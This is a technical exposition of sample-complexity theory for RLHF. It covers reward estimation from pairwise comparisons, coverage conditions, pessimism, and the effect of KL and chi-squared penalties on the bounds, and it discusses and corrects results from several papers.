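| Reward difference | Better response wins | Slope | Labels needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
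|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 400 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 509 |
| 5 | 99.33% | 0.0066 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 2.2 million |

The last column assumes that annotators label the same pair repeatedly, so the variance of the estimated difference after n labels is about 1/(n · slope). In the bottom two rows, annotators need that many labels to produce about 100 wins by the worse response. Only those wins carry information about how large the difference is. If the true difference is 5 and annotators label the pair 100 times, there is a 51% chance that they never pick the worse response. The data then look the same as they typically would for a difference of 10.

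If rewards have range B, no difference exceeds B, so the slope is never below σ'(B). The obvious conversion divides the error in probability by this slope. After squaring, the bound grows like e^(2B), which is too pessimistic because near-certain labels are also less noisy. Working with the Hellinger distance directly recovers one of the two factors. The distance grows at a rate of ½√σ'(u) as the reward difference changes, and it follows that H_i² is at least a fifth of σ'(B) times the squared error in the difference. Hence

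average squared error in reward difference ≤ 10 log(N/δ) / (σ'(B) · n) ≈ 10 e^B log(N/δ) / n.

Zhao and colleagues state their bound with the same factor of e^B. The last line of their proof, as written, squares the slope and would give e^(2B), but an earlier line using the Hellinger distance supports e^B.

If π_ref generates both responses independently, the expected squared error in their reward difference is twice the variance of Δ under π_ref. Comparisons therefore limit the variance of Δ under π_ref, while the regularised gap is determined by its variance under the policies in the gap formula.

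The factor 1/σ'(B) is about 5 when rewards lie between 0 and 1 (B = 1) and about 22,000 when B = 10. Zhao and colleagues attribute it to the curvature of the preference model. Their results support this, since the corresponding theorem for numerical ratings instead of comparisons has B² in place of e^B, which is 100 at B = 10. Their lower bound for comparisons leaves open whether the exponential factor is unavoidable, because the hard problems in its proof have rewards that differ by no more than 1/4.

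### Linear rewards

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, work out the case in which the reward is a weighted sum of d known features:

r_θ(x,y) = θᵀφ(x,y).

The features φ(x,y) might be the numbers that a language model computes just before its last layer, and fitting the reward then means fitting only that layer. Suppose that φ never has length above L and θ never has length above W. For the i-th comparison, let v_i = φ(x_i,y_i) − φ(x_i,y'_i) be the difference in features. The covariance of these differences (strictly, their second-moment matrix) is

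Σ_D = (1/n) Σ_i v_i v_iᵀ.

It measures how much the compared responses differed in each direction of feature space. The covariance-weighted norm of a vector a is ‖a‖_Σ = √(aᵀ Σ_D a). Applied to the error in the weights, it gives

‖θ̂ − θ*‖²_Σ = (1/n) Σ_i ( (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ v_i )²,

which is again the average squared error in the reward difference over the recorded pairs. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

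‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n) ),

where C is a universal constant and γ is the smallest possible slope, 1/(2 + e^(2LW) + e^(−2LW)). The lemma as printed has LW in the exponents, but two feature vectors of length L can differ by 2L, and the proof uses 2LW. The formula assumes that the comparisons vary in every direction that matters. Otherwise Zhu and colleagues add λI to Σ_D, a small amount of artificial variation in every direction, at the cost of an extra λW² under the square root.

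The proof compares the curvature of the loss with the noise in the labels. Let ℓ be the average logistic loss.

1. The second derivative of ℓ is (1/n) Σ_i σ'(θᵀv_i) v_i v_iᵀ, which is at least γ Σ_D. Moving from θ* to θ̂ therefore raises the loss by at least ½γ‖θ̂ − θ*‖²_Σ, on top of the linear term ∇ℓ(θ*)ᵀ(θ̂ − θ*).
2. But θ̂ minimises the loss, so the total change cannot be positive. The linear term must cancel the curvature term, which is possible only if ½γ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ is at most the size of the gradient ∇ℓ(θ*), measured in the norm weighted by the inverse of Σ_D.
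3. At θ* the gradient consists purely of label noise. It is an average of n independent terms with mean zero, and each of the d directions adds at most 1/(4n) to its expected squared size. With high probability the squared size is therefore of order (d + log(1/δ))/n. Dividing by γ gives the result.

Squaring the linear bound gives d/(γ²n), which has two factors of 1/γ where the Hellinger argument has one. The extra factor comes from the third step, which bounds the noise in every label by that of a fair coin flip. Standard large-sample theory for logistic regression removes it. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) uses that theory's formula for the covariance of θ̂, the inverse of Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i) v_i v_iᵀ, where p_i is the preference probability for pair i. The formula implies that the average squared error in reward differences is at most about d/(γn) for large n.

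We can use the same formula to estimate how much data a real reward model would need. LLaMA 7B has 4,096 features, according to Liu and colleagues. If developers fit only the last layer and every comparison is close to a coin flip, which is the most informative case, the average squared error is about 4d/n. With 170,000 comparisons, the size of the Anthropic dialogue dataset, the average squared error is 0.096, which means a typical error of 0.31 in the reward difference. The error would be lower if the features varied in far fewer than 4,096 directions, and Zhu and colleagues expect the features of meaningful responses to lie close to a low-dimensional surface.

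The weighted error can be small even when the error is large in directions that few comparisons tested. Suppose each of 10,000 pairs differs by one unit, 9,999 of them only in length and the other only in politeness. A weighted error of 0.01 then allows an error of about 0.01 in the weight on length, but an error of 1 in the weight on politeness. Zhu and colleagues show that a policy that relies on θ̂ in such directions can fail however large n is, and they optimise a pessimistic estimate instead.

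Their analysis also covers annotators who rank K responses at once, as in InstructGPT, whose developers split each ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Splitting preserves the √(d/n) rate, but n is the number of rankings rather than pairs, so the six pairs from a ranking of four responses improve the bound no more than a single comparison would.

For nonlinear rewards, their bound on the weights has an extra term that does not shrink as n grows. The likelihood argument avoids this term because it bounds errors in predicted differences, not errors in the weights, but it assumes that training finds the best fit in the whole class. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) also shows how well neural networks can approximate the true reward up to an additive constant.

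### When the exponential factor matters

A poorly estimated reward difference need not hurt the policy. Suppose that π_ref gives two responses equal probability, β = 1, and annotators compare the two n times. The regularised optimum picks the better response with the same probability p as the annotators. For large n, the estimated reward difference has a variance of about 1/(n p(1 − p)), and the regularised gap is about p(1 − p)/2 times the squared error in that estimate. The factors of p(1 − p) cancel, so the expected gap is about 1/(2n) whether the rewards differ by 1 or by 10.

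The factor greatly increases the number of labels needed when annotators have compared two good responses only with a poor one. Suppose the rewards are 6, 5 and 0. The good responses beat the poor one 99.75% and 99.33% of the time, a difference of about 0.4 percentage points. In a direct comparison, the better of the two wins 73% of the time. Estimating the difference between the two good responses through the poor one takes about 220 times as many labels as comparing them directly. If good responses are rare under π_ref, most comparisons that involve one will pair it with a poor response.

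A policy that already wins nearly every comparison learns little from winning more of them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, tested this by training Llama-3-8B with repeated rounds of DPO, using a reward model in place of annotators. In one version the current policy generated both responses, and in the other the second response came from the initial model. After three rounds, the first version beat the initial model 91.2% of the time and the second 89.4%, but their average rewards were much further apart, at −0.02 and −2.63 respectively. The paper's ablation table swaps these two rewards, but its discussion and main results fit only the order given here.

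### Choosing which pairs to compare

In the covariance formula that Shen, Sun and Ton use, each pair contributes p(1 − p) times the square of its feature difference, where p is the probability that one response is preferred to the other. They conclude that a good set of comparisons has varied features and moderate differences in reward. They compare a pair with very unequal rewards to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. The two properties can conflict, because responses with very different features often have very different rewards. Their method picks the batch of pairs that maximises the determinant of the total information, using the current reward model to estimate each p. They tested eight selection rules on two datasets and three language models, and two classical rules of this kind performed best and most consistently. Pairing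 responses to different prompts also improved results for the same number of labels, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* gives theoretical reasons to expect this.

Careful selection lessens the harm from near-certain comparisons but does not remove the exponential factor from a worst-case bound. Chen and colleagues remove this factor for a learner that can request new labels as it trains. The learner starts with π_ref as a fixed opponent that supplies the second response in every pair. It searches for a policy that beats this opponent as often as possible, with a bonus for policies that might win more often than the data so far indicate. The resulting policy becomes the next opponent, and the process repeats about B times.

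Even against a weak opponent, the learner can find responses that win clearly more than half the time, so each stage improves the reward by a constant amount. The opponent eventually becomes strong enough for its comparisons to fall on the steep part of the curve. If a response is at most 1 better than the opponent's, its shortfall in reward relative to the best response is at most 20B times its shortfall in win rate. The number of comparisons needed for an unregularised gap of ε is then of order

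d B⁷ log(N/δ) / ε²,

up to logarithmic factors. The learner never has to find out whether a poor response is 5 or 10 worse than a good one. The theorem therefore bounds the policy's loss but leaves the reward error on lopsided pairs as large as before, and it offers nothing to a developer with a fixed dataset.

The polynomial bound is also more limited than its name suggests. Apart from ranges near 1, B⁷ is smaller than e^B only when B exceeds about 21, and with a reward gap that large the worse response would win less than once in a billion comparisons. B⁷ falls below e^(2B) at about 6.6. The dimension d comes from a model in which the preference probability is linear in known features, so it is not the d of a linear reward. The theorem also needs β to shrink as data accumulate, so it gives the slow rate rather than the fast rate available at a fixed penalty. In experiments, a simplified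 version of the algorithm beat the baseline responses on held-out prompts 73.3% of the time after three rounds, a small gain over the 72.4% for repeated DPO.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also measure loss by win rate, but give a larger bonus to pairs whose feature differences are poorly covered by past comparisons. To set the bonus, they need a confidence interval for the reward difference. The interval's width is inversely proportional to the smallest slope, which brings back the exponential factor. When they run the method, they replace this theoretical width with a scale based on the median uncertainty of past comparisons.

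## Which responses the data must cover

The reward error Δ can be small on average under π_ref but large under the learned policy, because optimisation moves the policy towards responses with high r̂, including ones that annotators rarely saw.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. π_ref gives a long answer 50% of the time, a short one 49% and a medium-length one 1%, and their true rewards are 1, 0 and 0.5. If r̂ is correct for the long and short answers but 0.5 too high for the medium one, its root-mean-square error under π_ref is 0.05. The error is 0.5 under a policy that always gives the medium answer. The squared error is 100 times as large because this policy gives the medium answer 100 times as often.

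This calculation is a change of measure. For any policy π, on each prompt,

E_π[Δ²] = E_π_ref[ (π/π_ref) · Δ² ] ≤ (largest value of π/π_ref) · E_π_ref[Δ²].

A coverage condition is an assumption that limits the ratio π/π_ref, or some substitute for it. The main conditions differ in which policies they apply to.

### Four coverage conditions

Global coverage applies to all of them. It requires a constant C_glo such that, for every policy π, every prompt x and every response y,

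π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ C_glo.

One of these policies always gives the response that π_ref gives least often, so π_ref must give every response a probability of at least 1/C_glo. In the example, C_glo is 100. For a language model, C_glo is at least the number of possible responses, which is about 10^470 for responses of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use a weaker condition that applies only to policies near π_ref. For each radius ε, it requires a constant C_ε that limits the ratio for every policy whose average KL divergence from π_ref is at most ε. These policies form a "KL ball" around π_ref. A PPO-style policy lies inside such a ball if the fitted rewards are bounded. The reason is that π̂ maximises the KL-regularised objective under r̂, so it scores at least as well as π_ref, which incurs no KL penalty. Hence

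β · KL(π̂‖π_ref) ≤ E_π̂[r̂] − E_π_ref[r̂],

and with fitted rewards between 0 and 1 the divergence is at most 1/β. Song and colleagues note that developers routinely clip or normalise rewards, which keeps them bounded. DPO puts no such limit on its implicit reward, and they prove that it needs global coverage.

Single-policy coverage applies only to the regularised optimum. It requires π*_β(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ C* for every prompt and response. The data may then include very few bad responses, as long as the optimal policy rarely gives them.

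All three conditions ignore the fact that a reward model generalises from some responses to others. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, therefore also measure coverage on the reward class, building on the *Sharp Analysis* paper by Zhao, Ye and colleagues. For each prompt and response, they define

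D²(x,y) = the largest value of (g(x,y) − h(x,y))² / E_π_ref[(g − h)²] over all rewards g and h in the class.

D² is small for a response y if any two reward functions that nearly agree on the data must also nearly agree on y. The all-policy version of the condition limits the largest D² over all responses. The single-policy version limits D²_*, the average of D² over the optimal policy's responses. This definition is for numerical ratings, and the paper's appendix adapts it to comparisons.

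If the class allows any reward for each response, D²(x,y) is 1 divided by the probability that a data point consists of prompt x and response y. Structure in the class can make D²(x,y) much smaller. Suppose the reward is known to be a linear function of length, and the medium answer's length is halfway between those of the other two. The error on the medium answer is then the average of the errors on the long and short ones, so r̂ cannot be 0.5 too high for the medium answer and correct for the other two.

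The conditions give these constants in the three-answer example:

| Condition | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global coverage | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| KL ball of radius 1/β | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| Single-policy coverage | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Largest D², any reward allowed | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Largest D², reward linear in length | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Average D² under π*_β, any reward allowed | 2.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
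| Average D² under π*_β, reward linear in length | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The KL ball helps only when the penalty is strong. The policy that always gives the medium answer has a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6, from the reference policy, so the ball contains every policy once β falls below about 0.22.

A bound on KL also constrains a policy only weakly when some responses are extremely rare. If a policy moves 1% of its probability onto a response that π_ref produces about once in 10^46 samples, the ratio for that response is about 10^44, but the divergence is only about 1. Song and colleagues point out this exponential relationship and assume that C_ε is reasonably small. Their definition also averages the divergence over prompts but takes the largest ratio on any prompt. A policy can therefore stay inside the KL ball if it behaves like π_ref on almost every prompt and changes completely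 on a rare one.

### From data error to policy error

The classical decomposition bounds the regularised gap by E_π̂[Δ] − E_π*_β[Δ]. To use it, we need to control the error under both the learned policy and the optimal one. If a constant C limits the ratio for both policies, as it does under global or KL-ball coverage, then we can subtract the average error m = E_π_ref[Δ] on each prompt and apply the change of measure to each term:

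regularised gap ≤ √(E_π̂[(Δ − m)²]) + √(E_π*_β[(Δ − m)²]) ≤ 2 √(C · Var_π_ref(Δ)).

Song and colleagues instead apply the change of measure to pairs of responses, one from each policy. Each response contributes a factor of C to the squared error, so their bound grows like C rather than √C. Like the bound above, theirs does not account for prompt-level shifts.

The second-order route needs coverage of more policies, namely every π_t on the path from π*_β to π̂. If r* and r̂ both lie between 0 and 1, so does every reward on the path, and every π_t therefore lies in the KL ball of radius 1/β. Using the exact integral for the gap,

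regularised gap ≤ C · Var_π_ref(Δ) / (2β).

So a KL-ball condition is enough for both the slow and the fast rate, although Song and colleagues prove only the slow one.

With D², the change of measure no longer compares probabilities. By definition, the squared error on a response is at most D²(x,y) times the average squared error on the data. Averaging over the optimal policy's responses gives

E_π*_β[Δ²] ≤ D²_* · E_π_ref[Δ²].

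Single-policy coverage, in either form, controls the error under π*_β but not under the learned policy. Xiong and colleagues explain that the latter is difficult to control because the same dataset determines both the error r̂ − r* and the policy over which it is averaged, making the two statistically dependent. Optimisation tends to select responses whose rewards r̂ overestimates.

### Pessimism

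Pessimism uses an estimate r̂ that never exceeds r*, which removes the learned policy's term from the classical decomposition. To get such an estimate, we can compute a width Γ(x,y) such that, with high probability, the maximum-likelihood reward is within Γ of the true reward on every response, and then subtract Γ. This leaves

regularised gap ≤ E_π*_β[r* − r̂] ≤ 2 · E_π*_β[Γ].

A response with a very uncertain reward gets a low estimate, which discourages the policy from giving it. This does no harm when the response is bad, but it also discourages good responses, so the data must still cover the optimal policy's responses.

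With comparison data, the width must be measured relative to a baseline, because comparisons do not determine the level of the reward. Zhu and colleagues therefore subtract a reference vector ν from the features of every response. In their example, two responses have features (1,1) and (1,0), so comparisons between them depend only on the second weight. The uncertainty about the first response's reward is unlimited unless a baseline is subtracted, and choosing ν = (1,0) leaves only the uncertainty about the difference in reward between the two responses, which the data measure.

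The plain maximum-likelihood estimate can fail even when the data cover the optimum well. Zhu and colleagues prove this for a policy that always gives the response with the highest estimated reward, in a setting with no KL penalty. They construct a problem with four responses in which this policy's expected loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1, while the pessimistic policy's loss falls like 1/√n.

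The three answers show how such a failure can happen. Suppose annotators compare the long answer with the short one n − 1 times and with the medium one once, and the reward class allows any values from 0 to 2. The medium answer has a 38% chance of winning its only comparison. If it wins, maximum likelihood gives it a reward of about 2 and the long answer a reward of about 1. The policy then always gives the medium answer and loses 0.5. Its expected loss is therefore about 0.19 or more, however many times annotators compare the other two. Yet the data cover the best policy very well, with a constant of 2, because the long answer makes up half of them. Pessimism avoids the mistake because one comparison leaves the medium answer's reward very uncertain. The failure depends on the medium answer staying at one comparison as n grows. If it appeared in a fixed share of the comparisons, the plain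 estimate would eventually rank it correctly.

For linear rewards, the pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues has an unregularised gap of order Λ√(d/n), up to the slope factor from the previous section. Here d is the number of features, and Λ measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy's average features. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor on every problem with the same Λ.

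Xiong and colleagues extend the guarantee to the KL-regularised objective. Let φ̄(π) be the average features of a policy's responses, and let Σ be the sum of v_i v_iᵀ over all n comparisons plus a small multiple of the identity matrix, where v_i is again the difference in features. With high probability, their policy satisfies, for every comparison policy π in their class,

J_β(π) − J_β(π̂) ≤ 2w · ‖φ̄(π) − ν‖, with the norm weighted by Σ⁻¹.

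The width w is of order √(d + log(1/δ))/γ, up to a term from the added identity matrix, where γ is the smallest slope of the preference curve. In directions that the comparisons cover, Σ grows in proportion to n, so the bound shrinks like 1/√n. If ν is the average feature vector of π_ref, the right-hand side is zero at π = π_ref, so the learned policy is at least as good as the reference policy on the regularised objective, even if the data cover the optimum badly.

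That version penalises the uncertainty in a policy's average features. Xiong and colleagues also analyse a version that subtracts a penalty from each response's reward. Its bound is larger because uncertainties in different directions can cancel in an average, but not when each response is penalised separately. However, it is easier to use because developers can pass the reduced reward directly to PPO.

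Computing a valid width is much harder for a neural network than for a linear reward. Song and colleagues consider an earlier pessimistic method for general reward classes computationally intractable at the scale of language models. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty can act as a form of pessimism because it keeps the policy close to the data. Song and colleagues doubt that the penalty is strong enough, and conjecture that ordinary RLHF has no meaningful guarantee under single-policy coverage alone. Whether it is strong enough depends largely on β.

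### Coverage from the KL penalty

Kang's limit on how much optimisation can change a response's probability also supplies coverage. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, make a limit of this kind the basis of their analysis. Let f be any reward with values between 0 and 1, and let π_f be its optimal policy. Then

π_f(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) = exp(f(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = E_π_ref[exp(f/β)].

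The numerator lies between 1 and exp(1/β). Z(x) is an average of such numerators, so it lies in the same range. Dividing one by the other gives

exp(−1/β) ≤ π_f(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ exp(1/β).

This holds for π*_β, for π̂ if its fitted reward lies between 0 and 1, and for every policy on the path between them. It also holds for each prompt separately, so a policy cannot concentrate all its allowed KL divergence on a rare prompt. When π_ref generated the data, the coverage constant is therefore finite, however π_ref distributes its probability.

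| β | Largest possible ratio, exp(1/β) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 |
| 0.05 | 485 million |

At β = 1, the limit of 2.7 is far below the KL-ball constant of 36 in the three-answer example, because the ball contains many policies that are not optimal for any reward between 0 and 1. At β = 0.05, the limit is 485 million, which is far below the 10^470 of global coverage but still too large for a sample-size bound multiplied by it to be useful in practice. Doubling the range of rewards squares the limit.

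In the three-answer example where the plain estimate fails, the KL penalty works like pessimism at β = 1 but not at β = 0.1. Suppose n is 10,000, π_ref gives the answers with the same frequencies as the data, and the medium answer wins its single comparison. Its fitted reward is then 2, against 1 for the long answer and 0 for the short one. The learned policy gives the medium answer only 0.02% of the time at β = 1, but 69% of the time at β = 0.1.

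The exponential factor reflects a real need for data, not just loose algebra. Suppose all responses to a prompt have a true reward of 0, and π_ref gives one of them with probability 1/22,027. The regularised optimum is π_ref itself, so C* is 1, the best possible value. With 10,000 comparisons, this response has a 40% chance of never appearing in the data. Maximum likelihood then places no restriction on its reward, and r̂ might give it a reward of 1. At β = 0.1, the learned policy would give this response half the time, and the regularised gap would be 0.43. Ruling this out takes a number of comparisons of order exp(1/β), even with perfect coverage of the optimum. A pessimistic estimate would avoid the problem by giving the unseen response the lowest possible reward.

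Wu and colleagues prove a fast rate for the plain estimate, but the required sample size includes exp(2/β). The conjecture of Song and colleagues is therefore too strong if it means that the plain estimate has no guarantee at a fixed β. For the small β that developers often use, though, the conjecture is right in practice, at least in the worst case.

A different penalty can avoid the exponential factor. Zhao, Ji and colleagues study penalties that grow faster than KL as the policy's probabilities move away from π_ref, such as the χ² divergence, which is half the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² under π_ref. Under the χ² penalty, the optimal ratio π/π_ref is a linear function of the reward, cut off at zero, instead of an exponential one. With rewards between 0 and 1, the ratio is at most 1 + 1/β, or 21 at β = 0.05. They prove that the plain estimate achieves the fast rate with no coverage constant.

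In their simulations with 100 possible actions and rewards linear in 20 features, changing the data-generating policy changed the suboptimality gap under a KL penalty but made almost no difference under a χ² penalty once the sample was large. However, each gap is measured against the best policy under its own penalty, and those policies differ. The χ²-regularised optimum is easier to learn partly because it can move so little from π_ref. If π_ref gives an excellent answer once in a million samples, the χ²-regularised optimum at β = 0.05 gives it at most 21 times in a million.

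### The best possible rates

Xiong and colleagues' bound uses only single-policy coverage, but it has the slow rate. Zhao, Ji and colleagues show that the slow rate comes from the proof technique. The KL terms cancel in the classical argument, so the argument does not use the curvature that produces the fast rate. They also show that the right-hand side of the bound cannot shrink faster than 1/√n, except when φ̄(π) equals ν.

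Their own proof combines pessimism with the path from r* to r̂. Recall that π_t is the optimal policy for the reward r* + tΔ. As t increases, the average of Δ² under π_t changes at the rate

Cov_π_t(Δ², Δ) / β.

Under pessimism, Δ is never positive, so Δ² is largest where Δ is lowest. The covariance therefore cannot be positive, and the average squared error never increases along the path. In other words, the policy moves away from the responses with the largest penalties. The average is highest at the start, under π*_β, and the exact integral for the gap gives

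regularised gap ≤ E_π*_β[Δ²] / (2β).

(The paper's version has 1/β instead of 1/(2β), because it uses the mean value theorem.) This bound is second order in the reward error and involves only the optimal policy. For a class with N rewards, a sample size of order

D²_* · log N / (βε)

is enough for a regularised gap of ε, up to logarithmic factors. The earlier *Sharp Analysis* bound had the largest D² of any response in place of the average D²_*. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) obtains the same 1/ε dependence under single-policy coverage when the penalty is the KL divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π_ref‖π).

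Zhao, Ji and colleagues also prove that on some problems every method needs at least a constant times

C* · log N · min{ 1/(βε), 1/ε² }

samples when ε is small. Poor coverage of the optimum therefore multiplies the amount of data needed, and no algorithm can avoid this. The lower bound applies for C* between 2 and exp(1/(4β)). Some upper limit of this kind is unavoidable, since C* can never exceed exp(1/β).

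These two bounds do not quite match, because one uses D²_* and the other C*. Either quantity can be much larger than the other. In one of the paper's examples, D²_* is about d times C*. In another, the best of three responses is rare, but its features are the sum of the features of the other two. Here C* can be arbitrarily large while D²_* stays below 12, because we can infer the rare response's reward from the common ones.

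*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* closes the gap for the simplest reward class, in which every response to every prompt has its own unrelated reward. With S prompts and A responses to each, its pessimistic method subtracts a width proportional to 1/√N(x,y), where N(x,y) is the number of ratings of that response. This number is roughly nρ(x)π_ref(y|x), where ρ(x) is the probability of the prompt. The average squared width under the optimal policy is therefore about

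(1/n) · Σ_x Σ_y π*_β(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ SAC*/n,

up to logarithmic factors. Putting this into the second-order bound and the classical bound gives both rates:

regularised gap ≲ min{ SAC*/(βn), √(SAC*/n) }.

The paper proves lower bounds of the same order, up to logarithmic factors, for every penalty strength once n and 1/β are large enough. Both expressions equal β when n = SAC*/β², so the fast rate begins only once the gap has fallen to about β. With 1,000 prompts, 10 responses to each, C* = 5 and β = 0.1, the fast rate begins at about 5 million ratings, ignoring constants and logarithms. The slow-rate expression is 0.32 with a tenth as much data, and the fast-rate expression is 0.01 with ten times as much.

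The number of responses A appears in the bounds for two reasons. Under a strong penalty, the optimal policy gives every response some probability, so errors in the rewards of many responses add up. Under a weak penalty, the hardest problems have many equally good responses. If a third of the responses tie for best and π_ref is uniform, the regularised optimum spreads its probability over all the tied responses, so C* is only about 3. Without a penalty, a policy that always gave one of the best responses would also be optimal, and its ratio to π_ref on that response would be A. For the same value of C*, the KL-regularised class therefore includes harder problems, and the slow rate is worse by a factor of √A than the known optimal rate without a penalty.

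These matching bounds are for numerical ratings. Zhao, Ji and colleagues extend their own upper and lower bounds to Bradley-Terry comparisons and get similar rates. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the preference curve never becomes very flat, so using comparisons changes the constants rather than the rate. The factor SA is a greater obstacle for language models, because there are far too many possible responses to learn the reward of each one separately. Any useful guarantee must therefore use a reward class that generalises between responses, and the exact coverage requirement for such classes is still unknown.

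## Bounds for methods that fit a reward first (PPO-style)

A bound on the loss of a PPO-style method depends on the accuracy of the fitted reward r̂, the coverage of the data, and how reward error translates into policy loss. Published bounds differ mostly in this last step, where the classical decomposition gives the slow rate and the second-order argument gives the fast rate.

### A bound with an outside reward model

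Xu and colleagues bound the unregularised gap for a method whose r̂ comes from outside the n samples in the theorem. The method uses only the prompts from those samples, not their labels. It picks the policy π̂ in a class Π with the highest KL-regularised objective under r̂, averaged over the n prompts. Π contains π_best, the policy with the highest expected true reward. Rewards are bounded, and no policy in Π makes any response more than C times as likely as π_ref does.

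As before, let R(π) be the expected true reward of π, and let Ĵ(π) be its KL-regularised objective under r̂. Let Ĵ_n(π) be the average of that objective over the n sampled prompts. Adding and subtracting terms gives

R(π_best) − R(π̂) = [R(π_best) − Ĵ(π_best)] + [Ĵ(π_best) − Ĵ_n(π_best)] + [Ĵ_n(π_best) − Ĵ_n(π̂)] + [Ĵ_n(π̂) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − R(π̂)].

The third bracket cannot be positive, because π̂ maximises Ĵ_n. The other four lead to the bound as follows.

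1. The first bracket equals E_π_best[r* − r̂] + β · E[KL(π_best‖π_ref)]. A KL divergence is an average of log(π/π_ref), so it is at most log C.
2. The last bracket equals E_π̂[r̂ − r*] minus the KL penalty of π̂, which we can drop.
3. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality moves both reward errors to π_ref. For any policy π in the class, E_π|Δ| is at most √(E_π_ref[(π/π_ref)²]) times ‖r̂ − r*‖, the root-mean-square error under π_ref. The average of (π/π_ref)² under π_ref is the average of π/π_ref under π, which is at most C. Each error is therefore at most √C · ‖r̂ − r*‖.
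4. The second and fourth brackets compare an average over n prompts with the average over all prompts. Since π̂ depends on the sampled prompts, the proof has to control this difference for every policy in Π at once. That costs a term of order √(v/n) + v/n. Here v is the class's VC index, a measure of complexity that is roughly the number of adjustable parameters.

Together these steps give

unregularised gap = O( β log C + √(v/n) + v/n + √C · ‖r̂ − r*‖ ).

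| Term | Source | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| β log C | The penalty holds the policy back from π_best | A smaller β |
| √(v/n) + v/n | Training sees n prompts instead of all of them | More prompts or a simpler policy class |
| √C · ‖r̂ − r*‖ | r̂ misjudges the responses of π_best and π̂ | A better reward model or better coverage |

The main theorem treats C as a constant and omits it, so the bound is β + √(v/n) + v/n + ‖r̂ − r*‖. The appendix includes the factors of C but prints log⁻¹ where it should have log C.

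The v/n term hardly matters, because it exceeds √(v/n) only when v is larger than n, and the bound is then useless. Both terms account for the error in generalising from sampled prompts to new ones. They disappear if the optimiser returns the exact solution π_ref · exp(r̂/β) on every prompt, as the earlier sections assumed, because the solution for one prompt doesn't depend on which others were in the sample. For a class of a million policies and rewards between 0 and 1, 10,000 prompts are enough for every policy's average reward on them to be within 0.03 of its true average, with 95% confidence.

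Adding prompts does not reduce the reward-error term; that takes more comparisons. Suppose C = 10, β = 0.05 and the root-mean-square reward error is 0.05. The penalty term is then 0.12 and the two reward errors add up to 0.32, so the bound stays above 0.43 for every n. If r̂ is a maximum-likelihood fit to m comparisons from π_ref, its error falls like √(e^B log(N/δ)/m), where N is the number of candidate rewards and B is their range, so the bound has the slow rate, 1/√m, in the number of comparisons.

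The loss can be as large as √C times the reward error. Suppose π_ref gives a good answer 99% of the time and a bad one 1% of the time, with true rewards of 0.5 and 0, and r̂ scores the bad answer 0.6. The root-mean-square error is 0.06. At β = 0.01, the learned policy gives the bad answer 99.6% of the time and loses 0.50. With C = 100, the bound on the learned policy's reward error is 10 × 0.06 = 0.6.

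The theorem assumes the constant C in advance, for every policy in the class, so β appears only in the first term and the bound is smallest at β = 0. This does not justify dropping the KL penalty. If only the penalty keeps a language model near π_ref, the ratio of its policy to π_ref can be as large as exp(1/β), which grows as β falls. The factor √C for the learned policy is then exp(1/(2β)), or 148 at β = 0.1. The assumption is also strong for π_best. If a prompt has a single best response, π_ref must already give it with probability at least 1/C.

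### Linear rewards and inexact optimisation

Nika and colleagues fit the reward to the n comparisons themselves. Their rewards are linear in d_R features of length at most 1. The two reward errors then combine into a single product:

E_π_best[r* − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r*] = (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ( φ̄(π̂) − φ̄(π_best) ),

where φ̄(π) is again the average feature vector of a policy's responses. This is at most 2Λ_R times the covariance-weighted error in the weights, where Λ_R is one over the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix Σ_D. (To keep Λ_R finite, they add a small multiple of the identity matrix to Σ_D.) Inserting the weight error that Zhu and colleagues proved gives

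unregularised gap ≤ β · E[KL(π_best‖π_ref)] + O( (Λ_R/γ) · √((d_R + log(1/δ))/n) ),

where γ is the smallest slope of the preference curve.

Nika and colleagues summarise the second term as √(d_R/n), but Λ_R also depends on the number of features. Feature differences have length at most 2, so the eigenvalues of Σ_D sum to at most 4, and the smallest is at most 4/d_R. Hence Λ_R is at least √d_R/2, and the term is at best of order d_R/√n. With the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B and 170,000 comparisons, the term is about 20 before the unknown constant, although the gap it bounds cannot exceed 1. The term is this large because the bound requires coverage of every direction in feature space, including directions that neither π̂ nor π_best uses.

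The paper presents √(d_R/n) as the exact order, so that the loss could not fall faster. This cannot be right for the regularised gap at a fixed β. On each prompt, the range of Δ is at most 2Λ_R times the weighted error, and the regularised gap is at most range²/(8β). If the policy class contains the exact solution for every linear reward, it follows that

regularised gap = O( Λ_R² · (d_R + log(1/δ)) / (βγ²n) ).

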